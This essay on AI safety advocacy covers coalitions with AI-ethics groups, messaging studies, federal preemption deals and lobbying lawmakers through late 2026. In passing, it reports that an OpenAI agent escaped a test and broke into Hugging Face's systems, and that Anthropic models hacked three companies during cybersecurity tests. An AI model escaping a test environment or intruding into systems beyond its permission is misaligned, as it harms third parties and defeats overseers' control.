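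Many people who worked on present harms objected. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said people were using a "ghost story" to distract from the real problem. The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, worried that money and legislators' attention would move away from people AI was already hurting. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, a forum post from late 2023, collects these and other examples.

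Part of the complaint was that talk of extinction benefits the companies, because a firm that warns its future product could overpower humanity also advertises how powerful that product will be, while its current product escapes scrutiny. But companies can also use the opposite argument. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions might crowd out "proximate challenges".

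The post, written by someone who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety camp, looked for signs that present harms had lost out. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In August that year, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million and Timnit Gebru's research institute $1.1 million, both more than its previous grants to them. The best evidence for the critics was Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers replied that other international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. This evidence covers only a few months, and funders can take longer to change their priorities.

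### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 3,000 people, half American and half British. The third, in June, repeated the main measurements on 4,800 Americans.

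In each experiment, some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the result. Participants then rated what harms AI could cause, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

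The table shows how the answers of people who read about extinction differed from those of the control group.

| What participants rated | First measurement | Repeat with 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
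| How much immediate harms would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

The "could be chance" labels allow for the fact that Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, a few of which are likely to look significant by luck. The only result that supports the distraction theory is the borderline fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third one. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones.

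The study gives ethics advocates good reason to stop assuming that every warning about extinction makes the public care less about bias, but it doesn't address Buolamwini's point about money and legislation. Even if people worry about both, a committee with one hearing a month can't spend the same hearing on bioweapons and biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

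This means the two camps in a coalition can probably speak to the public separately without undermining each other. They still need to agree on how to divide scarce resources, such as a friendly senator's time.

### The case for a broad movement

Some organisers think AI safety advocates must ally with people who have other complaints about AI. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the safety cause can't match the industry's money and influence without partners that have power of their own. Companies depend on workers, customers, investors and voters, few of whom are currently protesting about superintelligence. McCoy says that when people care most about jobs, surveillance or their children, "it doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He thinks they are reacting to symptoms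 of the same problem, a small group of rich executives whom nobody can hold to account.

John Sherman, who now runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks advocates have to take "side roads". He imagines an Ohio family in which the father is nervous about AI at work, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, and the teenager spends hours with a chatbot. He would talk to each of them about the problem they already have.

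Research on messaging supports this as a way to get attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

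This method ranks messages well, but it can't show whether any of them would get people to act. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw losing them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on public engagement, so they have an interest in concluding that better messages would help.

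Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concern about everyday harms will make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. A more serious gap is that they didn't test whether people mobilised by everyday harms go on to demand such laws. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots may be satisfied when Congress passes an age limit, and may never think about who inspects frontier models.

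### The case against it

Leicht argues that a movement drawing on fear of unemployment, dislike of big companies and worry about the environment would end up serving those causes instead of addressing loss of control over AI. Those causes are easier to explain and suggest more obvious demands. He predicts an "everything bagel of populist commitments". Politicians could then answer the call for AI regulation with a popular law that does little to prevent catastrophe.

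Leicht thinks an AI safety movement would find it unusually hard to stay on course because it has no visible measure of success. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits, since everyone can see whether deaths are falling. Nobody can observe the risk of extinction fall after a law passes. When the technology changes and the movement needs a new demand, supporters who joined for the old one may feel betrayed. He contrasts this with the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different motives behind a single demand that never changed.

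The London march of February 2026 was a small test. PauseAI's partner, Pull the Plug, campaigns on AI's existing harms, and the two groups turned out in equal numbers. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march a great success in bringing the ethics and safety camps together. But Phil Hazelden, a programmer who came because he fears extinction, described the mood as "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he didn't want to support, according to Understanding AI. *March Against the Machines* (2026), by the climate group Extinction Rebellion UK, blamed an "extractive, individualistic system" and promoted a march for workers, migrants and climate activists. The alliance produced what was then PauseAI's largest protest, so it may have been worthwhile despite Hazelden's discomfort. Alienating Republican senators in the same way would do more harm.

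*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a forum essay on the related problem of polarisation, argues that if an astronomer warned that an asteroid might hit Earth and then spent her spare time posting about planning rules, people would start to doubt her warning. The essay claims that climate activists made a similar mistake by taking sides on unrelated issues, which made it easier for the fossil fuel industry to portray climate policy as part of a left-wing package.

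Some readers disagreed. One replied that the left already opposes the AI industry, and that keeping away from the left had led many people worried about safety to join AI companies instead of opposing them. The essay's author answered that a law needs Republican votes too. The warning about second causes doesn't rule out most of the alliances McCoy wants, because a campaign about chatbots and children is still about AI. But it is a reason for a safety group not to adopt its partners' views on immigration or the Middle East to be a good ally.

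The narrow groups that Leicht prefers are harder to capture, because their members joined for one reason. Encode, for example, has used its standing as a youth organisation to work on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Such groups can stay separate and still cooperate on particular issues when it suits them. The opponents of the moratorium worked in much the same way. The National Association of Evangelicals and the Teamsters both opposed it, and the evangelicals weren't asked to adopt the union's platform.

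The moratorium also shows that an opponent can win over narrow groups one at a time by offering each a concession. Cruz offered exemptions for children and musicians, the two groups Blackburn cared most about, and she accepted. The coalition held because one phrase was badly drafted and a lawyer caught it on a Sunday night. If the exemptions had worked, child-safety groups and the music industry might have dropped their opposition, leaving everyone else with a five-year ban. AI safety advocates are especially vulnerable to such a deal because they have few members and their issue is the easiest to leave out. They would need their partners to agree in advance not to settle separately, and would have to offer something in return, such as legal and technical help on the partners' own bills.

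### Data centres as a test

AI safety advocates have many potential allies among opponents of data centres, though the two groups could disagree on several points. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, to oppose a billion-dollar data centre reportedly meant for Meta. The township has about 8,000 residents, and the commission's meetings normally draw an audience of about three. More than a hundred people spoke, and the meeting went on past 2am. An organiser said the crowd ranged from young goths to grandmothers with walkers and was "not political", according to Understanding AI.

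Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to connect such residents to national AI policy with a bill they announced in March 2026. It would ban new data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, which would give companies a reason to want a law. When Sanders presented the bill, he mentioned jobs, democracy, privacy, emotional health and "our very survival as human beings", so nearly every group of AI critics heard its own concern.

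But these groups don't all gain from the same outcome. If a company builds in another state instead, residents win and may lose interest in AI, while the company still trains the same model. The building trades want the construction jobs, so an alliance with residents could drive away some unions. Safety advocates would need to know what counts as comprehensive legislation, because if a law on electricity prices and children's chatbots were enough to lift the ban, companies could go on building without accepting any rules for frontier AI.

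Safety advocates and the Sanders wing have also opposed each other in elections. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, a super PAC led by Brad Carson of Public First helped Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly defeat Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener ran for a House seat against opponents including Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Organisations can back different candidates and still work together on a bill, but it helps if they warn each other before taking sides.

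### Should an ally correct a partner's false claim?

The hardest disagreement is over water. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned it, and one analysis found that local opponents of data centres cited it in the press more often than any other reason. Understanding AI argues that the fear is greatly exaggerated, because data centres use little water compared with factories, farming or leisure. Some AI safety advocates agree, so they would be campaigning beside people whose main argument they believe is wrong.

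The claim isn't always false, though. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, say that data centres are depleting water reserves in drought-affected regions. An industry that uses a small share of a country's water could still strain one dry town's supply. Whether a resident is right depends on the local water source, what else draws on it and how the data centre is cooled, so a safety advocate who dismisses the worry by citing a national average could also be wrong.

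Safety advocates shouldn't repeat a clearly wrong claim about a data center's water use, even if it helps the campaign. Few voters back them, and lawmakers listen to them mainly because they expect accurate technical advice. An industry lobbyist who catches them exaggerating about water will use it to cast doubt on what they say about bioweapons. Relying on the claim is also risky for residents, since a planning board that rejects a project over water may have to approve it once the company changes its cooling system.

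A safety group that thinks its partners are making a mistaken argument would do better to raise the problem privately and offer a stronger argument than to attack them in public. If it issued a press release correcting the people of Howell, it would look as if it had taken the developer's side, and it would probably not be invited back. Electricity is the obvious stronger argument, because data centres use a great deal of it and other customers sometimes end up paying for the new power lines. It also appeals to people in both parties, since Josh Hawley, a Republican, says his constituents in Missouri are very worried about their bills.

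Sometimes a private correction isn't enough. If the false claim is about to go into a joint letter or a bill, the safety group should refuse to sign until its partners take it out. And if a lawmaker asks its expert whether a data centre will drain the local reservoir, the expert should give the figures for that site, even in front of the residents' organiser.

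## Should advocates fight AI companies or bargain with them?

A few months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, Dean Ball, the policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, and fellow writer Anton Leicht suggested that AI safety advocates strike a deal with the accelerationists. Congress would pass safety rules for frontier AI and, in exchange, override a range of state AI laws.

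### What each side would trade

Ball's version would mainly have written California's SB 53 into federal law. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, thought this was too little, because advocates already had SB 53 and wouldn't risk their alliances to get the same rules again. He suggested adding light government testing of models before release, or basic rules for a company as a whole. In return, advocates would have to let Congress override state laws on some subjects besides frontier safety and stop attaching their partners' causes to the bill.

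Advocates would gain rules that applied in every state, including states that would never pass their own. In return, they would lose the ability to pass laws through state legislatures, the only places where they had won binding American laws. Companies would follow one set of rules instead of many, but they would have to accept duties that a federal agency could enforce. Both sides would save the money they were preparing to spend on defeating each other's candidates.

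Leicht's main argument was that, as more voters came to care about AI, politicians would concentrate on jobs and children, and both safety advocates and accelerationists would lose influence. If safety advocates added a clause on frontier models to someone else's popular bill, he doubted that their partners would defend it.

Both sides had reasons to refuse to bargain. In a follow-up essay, Leicht described safety advocates who were waiting for the technology investors around President Trump to fall from favour, and investors who saw no need to compromise because they thought they had all the leverage. He told the investors that they brought Trump money and expertise but few voters, so their influence would shrink as AI became a bigger political issue. He told the advocates that populists who understood the technology less well would probably replace those investors.

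Advocates and companies can both turn down a reasonable deal when at least one side overestimates its chances of winning. Suppose advocates value a strong federal law at 100 points, a compromise at 50, and preemption without safety rules at zero, while companies value preemption at 100, the compromise at 50, and the strong law at zero. Advocates who think they have a 60% chance of winning expect 60 points from a fight, so they refuse the compromise. Companies that put their own chances at 70% expect 70 points and refuse it too. These estimates can't both be right, because they add up to 130%. Fighting also uses up money and goodwill. If that loss is worth 15 points to each side, the advocates expect only 45 points and should settle, but the companies expect 55 and should still refuse.

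The weakest part of Leicht's plan was its negotiating strategy. He advised advocates to start in private, and suggested that groups with close allies could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they weren't fighting the deal. Unions and child-safety groups had just helped to defeat the moratorium. If they had discovered that safety groups were quietly helping to override state laws, they would have had good reason never to work with those groups again. The discovery would also have confirmed critics' suspicion that safety advocates pursued influence in private.

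### Overriding state laws without Congress

Companies also had less reason to bargain while the White House was trying to give them preemption without requiring anything in return. Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, where the two conflict.

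None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law on its own.

States can still give way before a court settles the question. After the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's act, the state replaced it in May with a weaker law that mainly requires giving people notice. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had cleared a House committee without dissent when the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

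The pressure has limits. Fiefia won 69.5% of the vote in a June state Senate primary against a sitting Republican, and he plans to reintroduce his bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

### The Obernolte and Trahan bill

The proposal closest to Ball's bargain was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026 with two more members from each party. Like SB 53, it would have required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan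 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

Safety groups attacked the draft at once. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and helps lead Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake". He objected that the draft would make the states' existing rules the maximum anyone could require, when they should be the minimum. ARI had already begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control, but he didn't think its safeguards justified what the states would give up.

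More than 130 groups then wrote to congressional leaders asking them to reject the draft. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised the letter, and the signatories included the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause and Public Citizen. According to the Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, they argued that the confusing patchwork companies complained of did not exist, because states had passed few regulatory laws and had deliberately kept them consistent. CCIA, by contrast, counted 131 state AI laws in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that figure is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's assumption that AI would be adopted faster.

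Demand Progress exaggerated when it called the draft a ban on states regulating AI, and several of the harms it listed, such as pornographic deepfakes, come from how people use the technology. But the line between developing and using a model is hard to draw. If a state bars chatbots from encouraging suicide, a company could argue that the state is telling it how to train its model. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, warned Congress in June that the industry would use the clause this way in court.

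Obernolte and Trahan split the package in July and put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went much further than SB 53. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary renewed it based on new evidence, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

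The bill's preemption was narrower too. States could not impose new duties on developers in three areas that the bill covered: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Trahan's office, this persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, to support the bill. ARI was more cautious in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

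The Senate was working on a similar exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By the end of September, talks on the draft between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the text (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

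### Where preemption stands in December 2026

The midterms then gave Democrats a 56 to 44 majority in the next Senate and at least 259 seats in the House. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version of her bill with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

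| Proposal | Main duties on developers | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2025 | Roughly those in SB 53 | A broad range |
| Draft of June 2026 | Publish and follow safety plans | Those on developing AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Audits and, for the largest, licensed verifiers; government can suspend a model | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
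| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Also disclosure and audits when AI helps to build new models | Only those weaker than the federal law |

As of early December, Congress had not passed federal safety rules for frontier AI or a law overriding the states. Trahan had not released the full text of her new version by late November. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should preempt state ones. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

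So far, the advocates who refused the early deal look right. In about a year, the offer went from something like SB 53 with broad preemption to a much stronger bill with very little preemption. Leicht had predicted that frontier safety would get lost among more popular issues, and that even an alarming incident wouldn't change this. But the most prominent bill of the summer was about frontier safety, and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed others, including one that would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down.

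Even so, the better offer is still only a proposal. The Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they need in the Senate, and Trump could veto the bill, which would take two-thirds of both chambers to override. Leicht warned that a bill from one party was unlikely to become law, and Trahan's may end up with only one party's support.

The November version also gives companies much less reason to help. If strict state laws survive, a company that operates nationwide must still follow the strictest of them. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, put the industry's test this way at a December panel: "do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported the discussion.)

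### Working with the companies

Advocates can also cooperate with AI companies without waiting for Congress, by testing their models, advising on their safety policies, or working for them. The best reason to do this is access. In July, Hugging Face detected a break-in to its systems and disclosed it on the 16th without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agent had escaped from a test and that the company had deliberately left safeguards off. Outsiders could not have learned about the safeguards unless OpenAI told them or let them in.

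Access is becoming more important because companies increasingly use their models to do work that people used to do. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the models behave as they do. The people with the most relevant expertise mostly work for the developers. An advocate writing a rule about shutting down a model would do well to ask the engineers who would have to carry it out.

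Some of those engineers also share the advocates' worries. OpenAI employees pressed Greg Brockman over his political donations, and Joshua Achiam criticised the company's subpoenas while he worked there. Campaigners who treat everyone at a lab as an enemy make it harder for people like these to speak up.

The main objection to bargaining is that a company can withdraw whatever it grants. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). That is reasonable for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful, but the old pledge would have mattered precisely when rivals were close. Anthropic had not ruled out slowing down, since it said in November that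 it had delayed training its next model. Still, advocates who had relied on the pledge had no way to enforce it.

Cooperation can also help a company avoid regulation. If a respected safety group helps write a company's policy, a senator may conclude that the problem is being handled and no law is necessary. The group may then hesitate to criticise a company whose models it wants to keep testing. Outside testing doesn't guarantee safety either. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

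### The staff letter and the White House accord

Staff at AI companies made their own appeal in a July 2026 letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. By mid-September, their bosses were calling for something similar. Dario Amodei urged a slower pace in his essay of 12 September, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him.

The letter is hard to credit for this because other events that summer could each have moved the chief executives without it. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public in the same month, and Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with his public warning. Staff may well have mattered in private, since a company can't easily replace the people who build its models, but the public record doesn't show it.

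The government responded less warmly. On 14 September Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

Two weeks later Trump signed an accord on AI with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". The White House had been discussing voluntary standards with the companies since at least the start of July, so the accord continued a policy that predated the chief executives' appeals and probably the letter.

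The accord has some value for advocates because six companies have publicly accepted that outsiders should check their safety, which makes it awkward for them to call a compulsory audit unworkable. But a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, and the accord's supporters can cite it as a reason to delay legislation. The Senate talks had already stalled when Semafor reported on them on the day of the signing, so the accord didn't cause that delay. It also didn't end the demand for a law, since members of both parties were still circulating bills in December.

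### When a bargain holds

An agreement with a company or its allies in Congress is most useful when someone outside the company can enforce it. The FRONTIER Act is fairly strong by this measure, because state attorneys general who opt in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day even if the federal government did nothing. Its power to suspend a model is weaker, because only the commerce secretary could use it. A verifier could report an imminent catastrophe within 72 hours, and an unwilling secretary could still ignore the report.

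The order in which each side delivers also matters. Under the July bill, a new official at the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety plans and the licensing rules for verifiers. Governments often miss such deadlines. If preemption began on the day the president signed the bill, states could lose their powers long before the federal duties took effect. Advocates could ask that preemption begin only when the federal rules are in force, and that it end if a later administration repeals them.

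A deal also has to leave both sides better off than they would be without one, or one of them will walk away. Neither side's alternative is good enough to justify refusing every offer. Advocates can pursue state laws instead. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier safety laws, and Democrats took full control of six more states in November. Without a deal, companies still have a Senate in which a minority can block a bill, and a president who dislikes regulation.

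Fighting can therefore make bargaining easier. In June, ARI advertised against preemption in Trahan's own state. The advertisements threatened her reputation with her voters, but they asked for something she could grant. She revised her bill without turning against regulation, and by late July ARI was saying that the bill had improved. The campaign may not have caused the revision, since the 130 groups, the state lawmakers and the summer's incidents also added to the pressure for it.

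Finally, the negotiators' own allies have to accept the result. Safety groups could have backed the June draft, which addressed their main concern, but it would have taken away state powers that their partners still wanted to use. The July version lost fewer of those partners because it protected state laws on children and on the use of AI. Before a safety group agrees to anything, it should find out which state laws its partners can't give up and show them the text. The other side has allies to satisfy too. Trahan's November changes address many of the complaints she heard in June, but Obernolte has not accepted them, and the bill will need Republican votes in the Senate.

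## How can advocates win over lawmakers who do not yet agree?

By early December 2026, Trahan's bill was one of three serious federal proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Advocates who support these bills still need to win votes from undecided lawmakers.

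### Find out who can stop the bill

In the new Senate, four Republicans will be enough to pass a bill that every Democrat supports. But overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If no Democrat defects, advocates would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. They would probably have to ask for a weaker bill, because the eleventh most sympathetic Republican senator is likely to accept less than the fourth. Wiblin also suggests using must-pass legislation, such as government funding bills, because it is harder for a president to veto.

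Committee chairs can stop a bill before anyone votes on it by denying it a hearing, and they protect their committees' authority over their subjects. After the midterms, some incoming committee leaders in the House lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' role, according to Lau and colleagues. A group that had campaigned loudly for that panel would now be asking those same leaders to give its bills a hearing.

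Advocates who have overlooked someone like this usually notice a delay first. Members praise the bill, but nobody can say when the committee will take it up.

### Learn what each lawmaker already cares about

ControlAI's Leticia García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians or their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that party mattered less than personal background, though she had expected Labour and Conservative members to respond quite differently. The background that mattered included knowing computer science, having worked on environmental problems that require cooperation, or having a child in the technology industry. Everyone she briefed had agreed to a meeting, so members who dislike the subject may divide more along party lines.

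Voters' views on AI don't depend much on ideology either. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including Britain and the United States. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Being on the left or the right made no difference to this preference, but it was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally.

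That analysis pools seven countries, so it could hide a gap between American Republicans and Democrats. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slowed development.

In the same experiment, British respondents preferred international rules, while Americans had no clear preference, so the promise of a treaty may be a better selling point in London than in Washington. Well-educated people with high incomes and senior jobs cared less than others about putting safety first. Many legislators fit that description, so an advocate can't assume they share their voters' worries and may need to show them local polling.

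The experiment compared policies, so it can't show which arguments for a policy work best. The best-known research on that question concerns moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from the listener's values instead of one's own. In experiments published in 2015, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who also studied the activist's dilemma, found that people rarely do this unprompted. Liberals asked to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage mostly wrote about fairness and equality, but conservatives responded better to an argument that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans. Similarly, liberals were more supportive of military spending when they read that the armed forces help disadvantaged people get ahead.

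These were members of the public reading about familiar disputes, and a senator hearing from a lobbyist about a new subject may react differently. The idea is still easy to apply to AI. Suppose a bill would make companies protect their models from theft. An advocate could support that requirement with two true arguments, each suited to a different senator. The advocate could tell a senator who worries about China that a rival government might steal the most capable American models, and tell one who worries about corporate power that companies shouldn't decide alone how well to guard something so dangerous.

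Advocates can tell they have prepared badly when a lawmaker listens politely and asks nothing. A lawmaker who objects, or asks how the bill would affect a company in her district, has at least begun to think about it.

### Choose a demand they can grant

Partway through one of García Martínez's explanations, a parliamentarian stopped her and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A single member can't prevent superintelligence but can put a question to a minister, sign a statement or propose an amendment. García Martínez now mentions these options earlier in the conversation. She also advises advocates to decide in advance which parts of a proposal they can't give up. For example, someone who thinks either a carbon tax or tradable permits would work should be willing to accept whichever the decision-maker prefers.

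In a hypothetical committee of 21 legislators, eight support regulating frontier AI, six oppose it and seven are undecided. A bill needs 11 votes. Of the undecided members, two worry about start-ups, one wants proof that the danger is real, one dislikes new bureaucracy, and three fear the industry's election spending. Advocates are considering three demands. The broadest would require a government licence to train any frontier model, the second would require outside audits of the largest developers, and the narrowest would require companies to report serious incidents.

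| Members | Licences | Audits | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 supporters | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 undecided | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 opponents | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Votes in favour** | **7** | **11** | **13** |

The licensing bill loses by 7 votes to 14. Two of the usual supporters have AI companies in their districts and vote against it, and the only undecided member it wins is the one who wanted proof. The audit bill keeps all eight supporters, and its exemption for small firms adds the two members who worry about start-ups. It passes by 11 to 10, but if one supporter is ill the vote is tied, and in most legislatures a tie defeats a bill.

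A fourth undecided member supports incident reporting because it needs hardly any new bureaucracy. An opponent who is tired of learning about hacks from the newspapers also supports it. With two votes to spare, the advocates could try to strengthen the bill, perhaps by adding an outside investigation after each serious incident. The three members who fear election spending support none of the three bills, though they might if enough colleagues signed up first.

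A narrow bill is easier to pass but does less. Suppose licensing would be worth 100 points to the advocates and incident reporting 15. If licensing has a 5% chance of becoming law, it is worth 5 points on average, while reporting with a 90% chance is worth 13.5. Licensing is the better choice only if its chances are above 13.5%. The comparison also depends on how passing one law affects later ones, which is harder to estimate. Incident reports could give legislators the evidence they need to pass a stronger law, or the new law could convince them that they have already dealt with AI.

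The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is near the broad end of this range. It would pause all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both chambers sent it to committee.

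Wiblin thinks Congress could pass narrower measures soon. He expects wide support for protecting models from theft and tightening controls on chip exports to China. He also sees signs of wide support for protecting whistleblowers and requiring incident reports to Congress. He guesses that some of the popular measures could win 70 to 90 Senate votes. A majority that large is more plausible for these measures than for a pause.

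When a demand is too broad, lawmakers tend to say they share the concern but won't put their names to the bill. Companies may immediately endorse a demand that is too narrow because it would change nothing they do.

### Pick a messenger and find sponsors in both parties

Lawmakers often trust a colleague more than a campaigner. In Britain, Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, has led ControlAI's campaign in public (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). She may have less influence with Conservatives, but ControlAI's supporters also include Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI in the last Conservative government.

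García Martínez recalls that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to go first. The number then grew steadily with each round of briefings. Once it reached 40 or 50, supporters introduced colleagues, and each new signature took less work.

The choice of messenger can also weaken an advocate's case. Lawmakers may discount an expert whose funders have a stake in the policy, and a celebrity may get a meeting but be unable to answer basic technical questions. If the lawmaker's staff spend the meeting asking who funds the organisation, the organisation has sent the wrong person or disclosed too little about its funding beforehand.

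Sponsors from both parties are easiest to find before a bill is public. A Republican can shape a private draft and share the credit for it, but once Democrats have announced the bill, she has to explain why she is helping her opponents. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presented the proposed ban as the work of leading progressives, and one of the bill's original backers, Representative Yassamin Ansari, has since urged Democrats to put its main demands at the top of their agenda. That may rally Democrats, but it makes the bill harder for a Republican to cosponsor, even one who likes the idea of a ban.

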